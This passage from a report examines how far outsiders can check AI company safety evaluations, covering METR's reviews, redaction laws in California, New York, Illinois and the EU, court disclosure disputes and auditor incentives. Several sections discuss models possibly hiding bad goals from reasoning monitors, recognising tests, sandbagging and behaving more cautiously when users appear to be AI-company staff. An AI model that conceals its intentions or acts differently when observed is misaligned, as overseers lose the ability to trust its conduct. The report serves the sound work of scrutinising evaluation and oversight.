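METR graded each issue it raised as minor, significant or critical, and found no critical ones. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue created real uncertainty about a particular claim, but the conclusion still held. A critical issue would probably have affected the conclusion.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. Some of the final 12 were new, so METR must have removed more than 11 of the original ones. METR said that Anthropic had addressed many of its points, and that Anthropic's check of the review before publication had not led METR to change any conclusion or soften its tone. But METR did not publish the earlier version, so readers can't tell which issues Anthropic fixed and which METR decided were mistaken.

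The most important remaining disagreement was about whether Opus 4 could hide bad intentions. Anthropic argued that any effective strategy for hiding them would require complex reasoning, which the model would have to write out where monitors could see it. METR thought that keeping quiet about a bad goal might be simple enough for a model to do almost without reasoning, especially if training had discouraged it from writing such things down. METR also revealed that Anthropic's unpublished checklist answers described a limited amount of this training pressure.

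METR had a similar concern about Anthropic's behavioural tests. If Opus 4 had learned to recognise a test without saying so in writing, its good conduct during tests would be less reassuring. The third significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it decided that some kinds of sabotage were too complex for the model. METR pointed out that the difficulty of sabotage depends on a company's precautions, and that without any, current systems might be capable of some sabotage.

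METR still thought the risk was low, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm. An outsider can follow most of this reasoning and disagree with a particular step. Someone who takes hidden reasoning more seriously than METR did can see which of Anthropic's claims would become weaker. Readers can also judge some of METR's smaller objections without secret evidence. For example, Anthropic had treated the model's vulnerability to manipulative prompts as a sign of limited ability, and METR replied that a capable model could be just as easy to manipulate.

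### An evaluator's section in OpenAI's system card

OpenAI's system card included a section on METR's evaluation of GPT-5, and METR also published a longer report. Readers could therefore compare two accounts instead of relying only on the company's. Some basic facts were still hard to find. In comments on the online forum LessWrong, METR's Lucas Sato confirmed that METR had tested the version called gpt-5-thinking. He agreed that it would be good to specify this and said the system card was clearer about it.

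Sato also listed what METR had redacted from its report: details and specific wording from the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI on 1 August. He repeated METR's statement that none of this had affected its conclusions.

The missing extracts are probably the greatest loss to anyone who wants to check the work. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it decide that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Another researcher might have interpreted the longer extracts differently. A reader might also have needed the system card, the report and a comment thread to learn which version METR tested, what it found and what was missing.

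### A survey of 16 employees

METR took a different approach to a later report, in which Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of Anthropic's tests of the model's autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on surveying 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could.

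METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows what that summary left out. Five employees had initially given a different answer, as Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card, and the company had followed up with them. METR learned from correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the response with the others. The accurate result was that 15 employees thought the replacement was less than 50% likely and one had not directly said.

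A more serious problem was that the lowest probability an employee could choose on the questionnaire was "<50% chance", so a unanimous result was compatible with anything from no risk to nearly even odds. Employees also read in the survey that it was one of the main inputs into "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and one table included questions about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing might have led employees to understate what the model could do.

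METR knew the wording of the survey questions only because Anthropic had shared them privately. By quoting that wording, METR let readers judge the survey for themselves, which is more useful than just giving METR's opinion of it.

METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Outsiders could check much of that reasoning because they could also look for such reports. METR could not have made the same argument before the model's release, when a decision about the risk matters most.

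METR did not apply its four redaction tests this time. Anthropic's report contained no specific redactions that the company wanted METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and the survey, none of which the public could see in full. METR said Anthropic's summaries of the survey and the monitoring were generally consistent with what it had received, but it had not reviewed whether leaving out the evidence was appropriate. The tests have a weakness here, because they cover only passages that a company has cut from a text. A company that writes only a short summary has nothing to mark as redacted, even though its readers may learn less than they would from a redacted report.

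Readers of the 2026 reviews can see how Anthropic's response affected METR's criticism, which the bare totals from October 2025 don't show. In one case, METR published its original review alongside an updated version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and described the one significant and one minor issue it had removed. METR (2026) had done much the same in March, with two versions of a review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6.

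### How fast is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

By autumn 2026 METR had far more access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

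METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

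Readers could check how much the headline figure depended on METR's methods. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and that it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR said this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors' models. Outsiders can decide which explanation is more convincing and adjust the estimate accordingly.

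Checking the scores is harder, because some are for unreleased models that outsiders can't run. These models matter to the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that someone who looked only at public models could argue there had been a single jump and otherwise no change in pace. METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models either.

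Anthropic's redactions also covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Because METR was reporting that it had not found something, readers would particularly want to know where it looked. METR did provide a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could at least see roughly what was missing.

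Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that the redacted evidence made a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Having many people who disagree read the evidence is most useful when it is ambiguous in this way.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had made a similar point in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argued that it was premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies, because the companies rarely make standardised safety claims and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Unlike an accountant, who can apply known rules to confidential books, an evaluator of AI risk often has to invent the method too,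 and outsiders can't improve a method if they can't see what it was applied to.

Cotra later used one good public number to judge whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its policy, though she had not worked on the acceleration assessment or seen the unredacted version. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) describes the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration: progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, for reasons plausibly attributable to AI. Cotra compared METR's public findings with that definition and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" it. Given the range of estimates, readers may think she was too confident, but they can see how she reached her conclusion.

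METR also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below double, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be more than double. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

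The public statement was defensible as a best estimate, but it left out the company's doubt about whether it had passed a figure that mattered under its policy. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out the omission.

The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee then asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She repeated the company's commercial reason for the redactions, but accepted that withholding the redacted material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

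The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason to keep information out of a public document is not necessarily a good reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee. His argument seems right in principle, because the harm White described would come from competitors reading the report. Each additional reader makes a leak somewhat more likely, but Anthropic had already accepted some of that risk when it gave METR access.

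### The four checks applied

For each document, the table shows how far an outsider could check the account of the evaluator's access, the accuracy of the reporting, the inferences and the omissions.

| Document | Access | Reporting | Inference | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on sabotage risk, October 2025 | Good: lists the documents, the questions and the single interview | Poor: checklist answers and test data remain secret | Good: explains each objection and how much it matters | Fair: Anthropic marked its redactions and METR identified the material ones |
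| METR's section in the GPT-5 system card, August 2025 | Fair: identifies the version tested | Poor: even METR's longer report lacks some reasoning extracts | Fair: the conclusion depends partly on OpenAI's checklist answers | Fair: Sato listed the redactions in a forum comment |
| METR on automated research, May 2026 | Good: describes the private material and the dates of the review | Fair: quotes the survey and corrects the count | Good: relies heavily on public evidence | Poor: no judgement on whether Anthropic should have withheld evidence |
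| METR on research acceleration, November 2026 | Good: gives the length of the work and the kinds of data | Poor: Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence | Fair: readers can examine the index but not the bottleneck analysis | Fair: lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss |

The easiest thing for reviewers to disclose is what access they had, and they can do it briefly. Jurkovic and colleagues told readers of METR's October 2026 review that they had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and that the review was relatively lightweight, which should keep readers from mistaking it for an investigation.

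Reporting is still the weakest point, and deeper access hasn't improved it. METR saw far more in 2026 than in 2025, but the additional evidence was more sensitive, so Anthropic withheld more of it from publication. The May review did best on reporting because the private evidence that mattered was a badly worded questionnaire, which METR could quote without helping a competitor.

### Do companies act on the findings?

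Anthropic corrected its reports after METR's criticism, but it is harder to tell how often outside evaluations change a model or a safeguard. Stephen Casper, who led the 2024 paper on black-box access, and three colleagues looked for public evidence of such changes for *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Belfer Center published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

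Of these, 211 were adverse findings that might indicate a safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. A response counted only if it was a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly attributed it to the evaluation.

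Companies may have acted on some of that 86% of serious findings. A company might fix a problem without announcing it, or fix it for several reasons and credit none of the evaluators. METR's work with Anthropic may include an example. In May 2026 METR recommended that Anthropic track more direct signs of AI progress, such as its spending on different inputs to research. By that autumn Anthropic was giving METR data on the computing power it used for each kind of training. METR's advice may have contributed to this, or Anthropic may have planned to collect the data anyway.

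Even so, the figure is a fair measure of what outsiders can confirm. A reader who learns of a serious flaw from a published evaluation usually can't find out whether the company acted on it. Secrecy explains only some of this silence, because a company could often say that it had fixed a problem without revealing how.

The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some effect on government policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action. They compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes could make companies respond more consistently.

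## What does the law require when a company withholds part of a safety report?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes large AI developers publish safety documents but lets them choose what to redact, without any official's approval. European Union law gives regulators more of the withheld material, and in disputes over automated decisions about individuals, it lets an authority or a court decide what stays secret. What METR or Transluce can publish under its own name still depends mainly on its agreement with the company.

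### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which broadly means the risk that a model contributes to an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part.

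California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets a developer make redactions that are "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of the redactions in the published version and keep the unredacted information for five years.

If a developer removes from its safety report the amount of computing power used to train a model, it would have to tell readers that it had removed a figure of this kind because the figure was a trade secret. That roughly covers two of the four tests METR applied in 2025, scope and justification, though the company does the explaining itself. It doesn't have to say whether the missing figure affected its conclusions, which is usually what readers most want to know. The duty also applies only "to the extent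 permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so a developer can leave the description vague if a clearer one would reveal the secret.

"Necessary" is a fairly strict standard, but it depends on enforcement. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation and lets only the state's Attorney General sue for them. Neither the Attorney General nor any other official automatically receives the unredacted documents. The Attorney General could presumably demand them in an investigation, which is the main use of the five-year rule, but would first need a reason to doubt the company's explanation for the redactions, which might look sensible.

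The state receives some information that the public doesn't. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law because the legislature believed publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

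Under SB 53, a developer can comply by publishing a short summary of an outside evaluation. The evaluator's full findings can therefore stay private without any redactions, as happened with much of the evidence behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report. Better enforcement of the redaction rule would not fix this weakness. A summary that concealed a serious finding might break the law's separate ban on materially misleading statements, but that ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

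The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's redaction rule almost word for word. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Only the Attorney General can enforce the redaction rule, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act expressly gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the Attorney General, Letitia James, had set up a dedicated team to enforce the act.

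New York's law could become stricter than California's without another vote. A new office in the state's financial regulator can make rules that may include further reporting or publication requirements, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. In principle, the office might use this power to ask developers for more than a summary.

### The Illinois audit

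*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, as the first state law to require independent annual audits of large AI developers. The act takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the developer to give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result.

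The audit report must name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their method and the kind of information they reviewed. Cotra objects that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. That objection matters less here, because the auditor mainly has to establish whether a company did what the law and its own framework required.

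The act also creates an indirect check on redactions. The auditor has to report whether the developer complied with the act's entire section on safety documents, which includes the redaction rule. An auditor who has read the full text of a risk framework could therefore report that the developer had cut a passage without good reason. The auditor can't restore the passage, but readers and the Attorney General would know about the problem.

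That check is weaker for the audit report itself. The developer receives the report, redacts it, and has 30 days to publish the redacted copy with a summary. The auditor has no stated right to comment on these redactions, and its next chance to criticise them would be in the following year's audit. The developer may be able to redact some of that criticism too, if it can cite one of the permitted grounds.

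The state gets the same redacted copy as the public. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act again allows the developer to make redactions. The act also exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from freedom of information requests, so the legislature seems to have expected that officials would sometimes have them. But the developer has no duty to provide one. It only has to keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

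### What European regulators receive

The European Union's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report within three months of receiving it. The act is in force, but it regulates online services, so it covers an AI model only when the model is part of one.

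Under Article 42, a company may remove information from the published report if it considers that publication might reveal confidential information, create significant security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. It must then send the complete report to the European Commission and to the regulator in the country where it is established, with its reasons for each removal.

This test is looser than California's, since the company only has to consider that publication might do harm. Under Article 42, officials get the removed text and an explanation, but the public is entitled to neither. California requires a public explanation but doesn't automatically give officials the text. The European approach is probably better at deterring abuse, because the company knows that someone with the power to fine it will read the removed passage. But readers can't tell whether the Commission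 has looked at the removals, and the Commission doesn't have to approve them before publication.

The relevant document for advanced AI models is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Signatories can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which have applied to new models since August 2025. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026.

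The code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. A company can skip this only if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early enough and found nobody suitable. A company that skips the testing must justify this in a report on the model to the AI Office, a part of the Commission. The report must be unredacted unless a national security law requires redactions.

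The public gets at most a summary of the report. A signatory publishes one only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks, and can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office can compare the summary with the original, ask for more documents, or test the model itself with the help of independent experts. But it may not see everything the evaluators wrote, because the signatory has to pass on their reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A restrictive contract with an evaluator could therefore limit what the AI Office learns.

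### A trade secret in front of a judge

European data protection law goes further and requires someone outside the company to decide what can be withheld. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the EU's Court of Justice in February 2025, concerned an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month contract by a mobile phone operator that relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at the assessment, and the company argued that the details were a trade secret.

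The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

If a company believes that such an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret, because a country can't decide in advance which interest prevails in every case.

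The company therefore can't withhold information just by calling it a trade secret. The Court also didn't require the authority to accept the company's estimate of the harm, whereas the Belfast coroner had to accept the minister's estimate unless it was irrational. The person still has to argue without seeing the information, and the ruling doesn't provide anyone like a special advocate to help. The protection is also less definite than the gist in *AF (No 3)*, because the authority weighs the interests case by case. However, the underlying regulation states that trade secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information.

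A person has this right only if a company has used their personal data to make a significant automated decision about them. Someone reading a redacted report on whether a model could help build a weapon has no such decision to challenge, so they can't use this ruling to have a judge review the missing passages.

### A federal test with unpublished rules

The US government's own review of AI models gives outsiders even less information. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary system in which federal officials can examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. By August the government had completed a framework for these reviews and gone through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but it did not publish the framework (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

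The Next Web reported that the tests of hacking ability are classified, as is the threshold for which models the framework covers. Officials share the threshold with developers "as appropriate". The framework itself is not classified, but an official said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Sources quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

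The government, like other evaluators, has good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Those reasons are much weaker for the framework's basic rules, such as who does the testing and what happens after a bad result. If a company announces that its model has been through federal review, outsiders can't tell what the review involved or whether a model could fail it. Semafor reported concerns in the industry that even some companies, those the government had not briefed, might stay out of the system because they knew too little about it.

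Outsiders also get less information than they used to. In June, Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the executive order.

### Who decides what stays secret

Of these rules, only the one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* routinely sends a disputed secret to an independent decision-maker. The table shows how the others compare.

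| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What readers learn about a gap | Who receives the full version | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | The kind of information and the reason, as far as secrecy allows | Nobody automatically | The company, unless the Attorney General sues |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | As in California | Nobody automatically | The company, unless the Attorney General sues |
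| Illinois audit reports | Audits begin in January 2028 | As in California | The auditor writes it and the company keeps it; the state gets a redacted copy | The company, though a later audit can criticise it |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 42 | In force | No explanation required | The Commission and a national regulator | The company at first; the Commission can take action |
| EU code of practice | In operation for companies that signed | Usually nothing, because the public version is a summary | The AI Office | The company at first; the AI Office can ask questions |
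| EU data protection law, under C-203/22 | In force | The person affected gets an explanation | A data protection authority or court, if the company claims secrecy | The authority or court |
| US federal testing framework | In use, voluntary | Almost nothing | The government; it briefs selected companies | The government |

### What happens when claimants ask an American court

A person who believes that an AI system has harmed them can sue, and an American judge can order a company to hand over evidence even if the company claims it is secret. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines how such requests turn out. It describes a "Catch-22" in which the claimant can't justify a request for evidence without knowing more about the system, and the company doesn't have to reveal more until the claimant has justified the request.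 Many of the cases studied were dismissed or settled before trial.

Cen and colleagues' clearest figures are for TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. They found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over access to its source code, and the court refused to order disclosure in 21. In one of these, the 2015 California case *Chubbs*, the court thought the defendant could assess the program from patents, published articles and validation studies. Much of that evidence came from TrueAllele's developer, who had a financial interest in the program and testified for the prosecution.

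A New Jersey court reached the opposite result in *State v. Pickett* (2021). It noted that the developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies supporting TrueAllele. The defence could also cite a similar program, FST, which left out some of the DNA data. The description of FST's method did not mention this omission, which tended to overstate the evidence of guilt. The defence knew about it only because a federal judge had ordered the release of FST's source code in an earlier case. Someone challenging the first program of its kind would have no such example to cite.

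The TrueAllele figures come from criminal cases about one product, and the paper's other cases are illustrations, so they can't show what share of AI lawsuits fail for lack of evidence. A refusal also doesn't prove that the code contained a mistake. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company had to show the secret to the authority or court before anyone weighed the two sides' interests. In *Chubbs*, by contrast, the defendant had to prove a need for the code first, and the court never learned whether it contained anything useful.

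Sometimes a court allows the use of a secret system and requires a warning rather than disclosure. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a proprietary score of a defendant's risk of reoffending at sentencing. It required the accompanying report to warn that the method was proprietary and that nobody had validated the score on Wisconsin's population. This warning resembles METR's comments on Anthropic's redactions. It may make a careful reader more cautious, but it did not help Eric Loomis find out whether his score was wrong.

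A company's public promises can give people grounds to sue without first seeing inside its systems. Families suing UnitedHealth over a program that predicted how much care elderly patients needed got further than many others because the insurer's policies had promised that doctors would make these decisions. The families could therefore argue breach of contract. The frameworks that AI developers publish under SB 53 are also public promises, but under that act only the Attorney General can seek a penalty when a developer breaks one.

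Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test to help judges decide these disputes, based partly on the idea that one kind of access can often replace another. A company that won't reveal its source code might offer supervised testing, or records of how people have used the system. This could resolve some disputes over trade secrets, but a substitute can put a heavy burden on the claimant. When The New York Times and other newspapers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, the company let them search its training data on two virtual machines (computers that exist only as software) it had set up. After the newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching, the programs and search results on one machine were lost. The Times blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had used the machine.

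## How much should a clean report reassure someone who cannot see the evidence?

Most outsiders will never obtain an AI company's records through a court, so they have to judge an audit by its published report. A clean report, in which the evaluator reports no serious problem, is the hardest kind to interpret. There may have been no serious problem, but the evaluator may also have missed one, or found one that the published report leaves out.

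### A worked example

A reader can work out how reassuring a clean report should be from three numbers:

- p is the chance that the company has a serious problem, as the reader judged it before the report came out.
- d is the chance that the evaluator finds the problem if it exists.
- s is the chance that a problem the evaluator has found never reaches the public, so that the report still looks clean.

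Assume also that evaluators never raise false alarms. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance of a serious problem after a clean report:

p(1 − d(1 − s)) / [p(1 − d(1 − s)) + 1 − p]

If 200 of 1,000 audited companies have a serious problem (p = 0.2) and evaluators detect 80% of these problems (d = 0.8), they find 160 and miss 40. If they publish everything they find, 40 of the 840 clean reports are wrong, or about 5%. If half of the problems they find never reach the public, another 80 companies with serious problems get clean reports, so 120 of 920 are wrong, or 13%.

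| Chance of finding the problem (d) | Chance that a found problem stays hidden (s) | Chance of a problem after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 5% |
| 80% | 50% | 13% |
| 100% | 50% | 11% |
| 30% | 0% | 15% |
| 30% | 50% | 17.5% |

The report could have the same wording in all five cases. In the last one, readers learn almost nothing from it, since they began at 20%. A clean report is less reassuring from an evaluator who finds every problem but has half of its findings go unpublished than from one who misses a fifth of the problems and publishes the rest. Better access therefore can't make up for poor publication rights, nor does freedom to publish make up for a narrow investigation, as the fourth row shows. Readers need to know the scope of the audit and the evaluator's right to publish as much as the finding.

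The answer also depends on how likely the reader thought a serious problem was before seeing the report. With d at 0.8 and s at 0.5, someone who started at 50% should still put the chance at 37.5% after a clean report, while someone who started at 5% should end up at about 3%. Readers with different views of the company can therefore interpret the same report correctly and still disagree.

### Estimating d and s

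Nobody knows the true values for any AI audit, but a report can help readers make a sensible guess. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. They may have had a good chance of finding a flaw in its argument, but they had almost no chance of finding an incident that Anthropic had left out. A reader therefore needs a separate value of d for each kind of problem.

The audit team's expertise also affects d. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team should match the development team role for role, because nobody can audit work that no one on the team understands. He also thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

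Even a well-staffed team may get misleading results from the model itself. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't. An embedded evaluator could easily look like an employee to the model.

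The value of d is especially uncertain for the risk of losing control of AI. As Cotra notes, it is hard to tell whether a model does well on a behavioural test because it behaves well or because it learned in training to pass such tests. A reader should probably try both a plausible value of d and a low one, and see how much the answer changes.

The evaluator's publication terms are the best guide to s. If they allow the evaluator to say whether the company's redactions affected the findings, and the evaluator says they did not, the company's contribution to s should be low. But the evaluator may also drop a finding before the company sees a draft because it decides the finding isn't worth an argument, and the publication terms don't show how often that happens.

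### What silence tells a reader

Economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that, under some conditions, readers should assume the worst when someone who could reveal information keeps quiet. Suppose sellers know the quality of their goods on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally common, and can prove their score at no cost but can't fake it. If buyers assume that silent sellers average 50, every seller above 50 does better by revealing its score. The remaining silent sellers then average 25, so those above 25 reveal theirs too. This continues until only the sellers with the lowest score have no reason to reveal it.

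The argument works only if buyers know that a silent seller has something to reveal. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when buyers don't know this, sellers with bad results can gain by staying silent. Suppose that half of the sellers have never tested their goods and have no way to prove it. Buyers can't distinguish an untested seller from one with a bad result, so they don't assume the worst about silent sellers. On the same scale, they would value a silent seller's goods at about 41, and every tested seller with a score below that would do better to keep quiet.

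A marked redaction in an audit report is closer to Grossman and Milgrom's case, because readers can see that the company has withheld something. They still shouldn't always assume the worst, because the argument also requires that disclosure not harm the company, and a company with an excellent safety record may be protecting a real trade secret. An unmarked omission is Dye's case, because readers can't tell whether anything is missing, and a company with something to hide benefits from that doubt. METR's "silent exit option" is also Dye's case, because it lets a company with a bad result look like one that never took part.

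This also affects how a company would want to use a veto. Suppose the companies in the example can't remove a finding from a report but can block the whole report, and they do so for 80 of the 160 problems found. If companies have no other reason to block a report, outsiders who know that these audits took place can infer that all 80 companies had a serious problem. If outsiders don't know about the audits, they can't tell the 80 companies apart from those that nobody has audited.

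It helps if evaluators announce an audit before they know the result. Transluce described its pilot at OpenAI about three weeks before it began and said it would publish a final report, so people will notice if none appears. Similarly, METR has the right to comment on Anthropic's redactions, so readers know to allow for gaps within a report.

Such rights are useful only if the evaluator is willing to use them, and an evaluator that wants the company to invite it back has a reason to soften its criticism.

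### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how such incentives affect auditors comes from a field experiment on industrial pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where highly polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. The plants chose and paid their own auditors, who visited about three times a year to measure air and water pollution.

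The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

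The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were due for this kind of audit. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
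- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, and that 73% of plants were just below it. The repeat checks found 59% of plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

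Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80% but did not stop. Auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where they had the new incentives. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the result.

If the repeat checks were right and auditors never reported a compliant plant as a violator, these figures imply that about a third of the "compliant" readings under the old system came from plants over the limit, compared with about 8% under the new one. Both kinds of reading would have looked the same to an official who saw only the audit report.

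Plants also polluted less under the new system. Six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Limiting the influence of a few extremely high readings at plants under the old system reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The worst polluters probably responded most because they had the most to fear from honest audits. According to the regulator's records, it seldom imposed its harshest penalties on plants slightly over a limit, but usually did so when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

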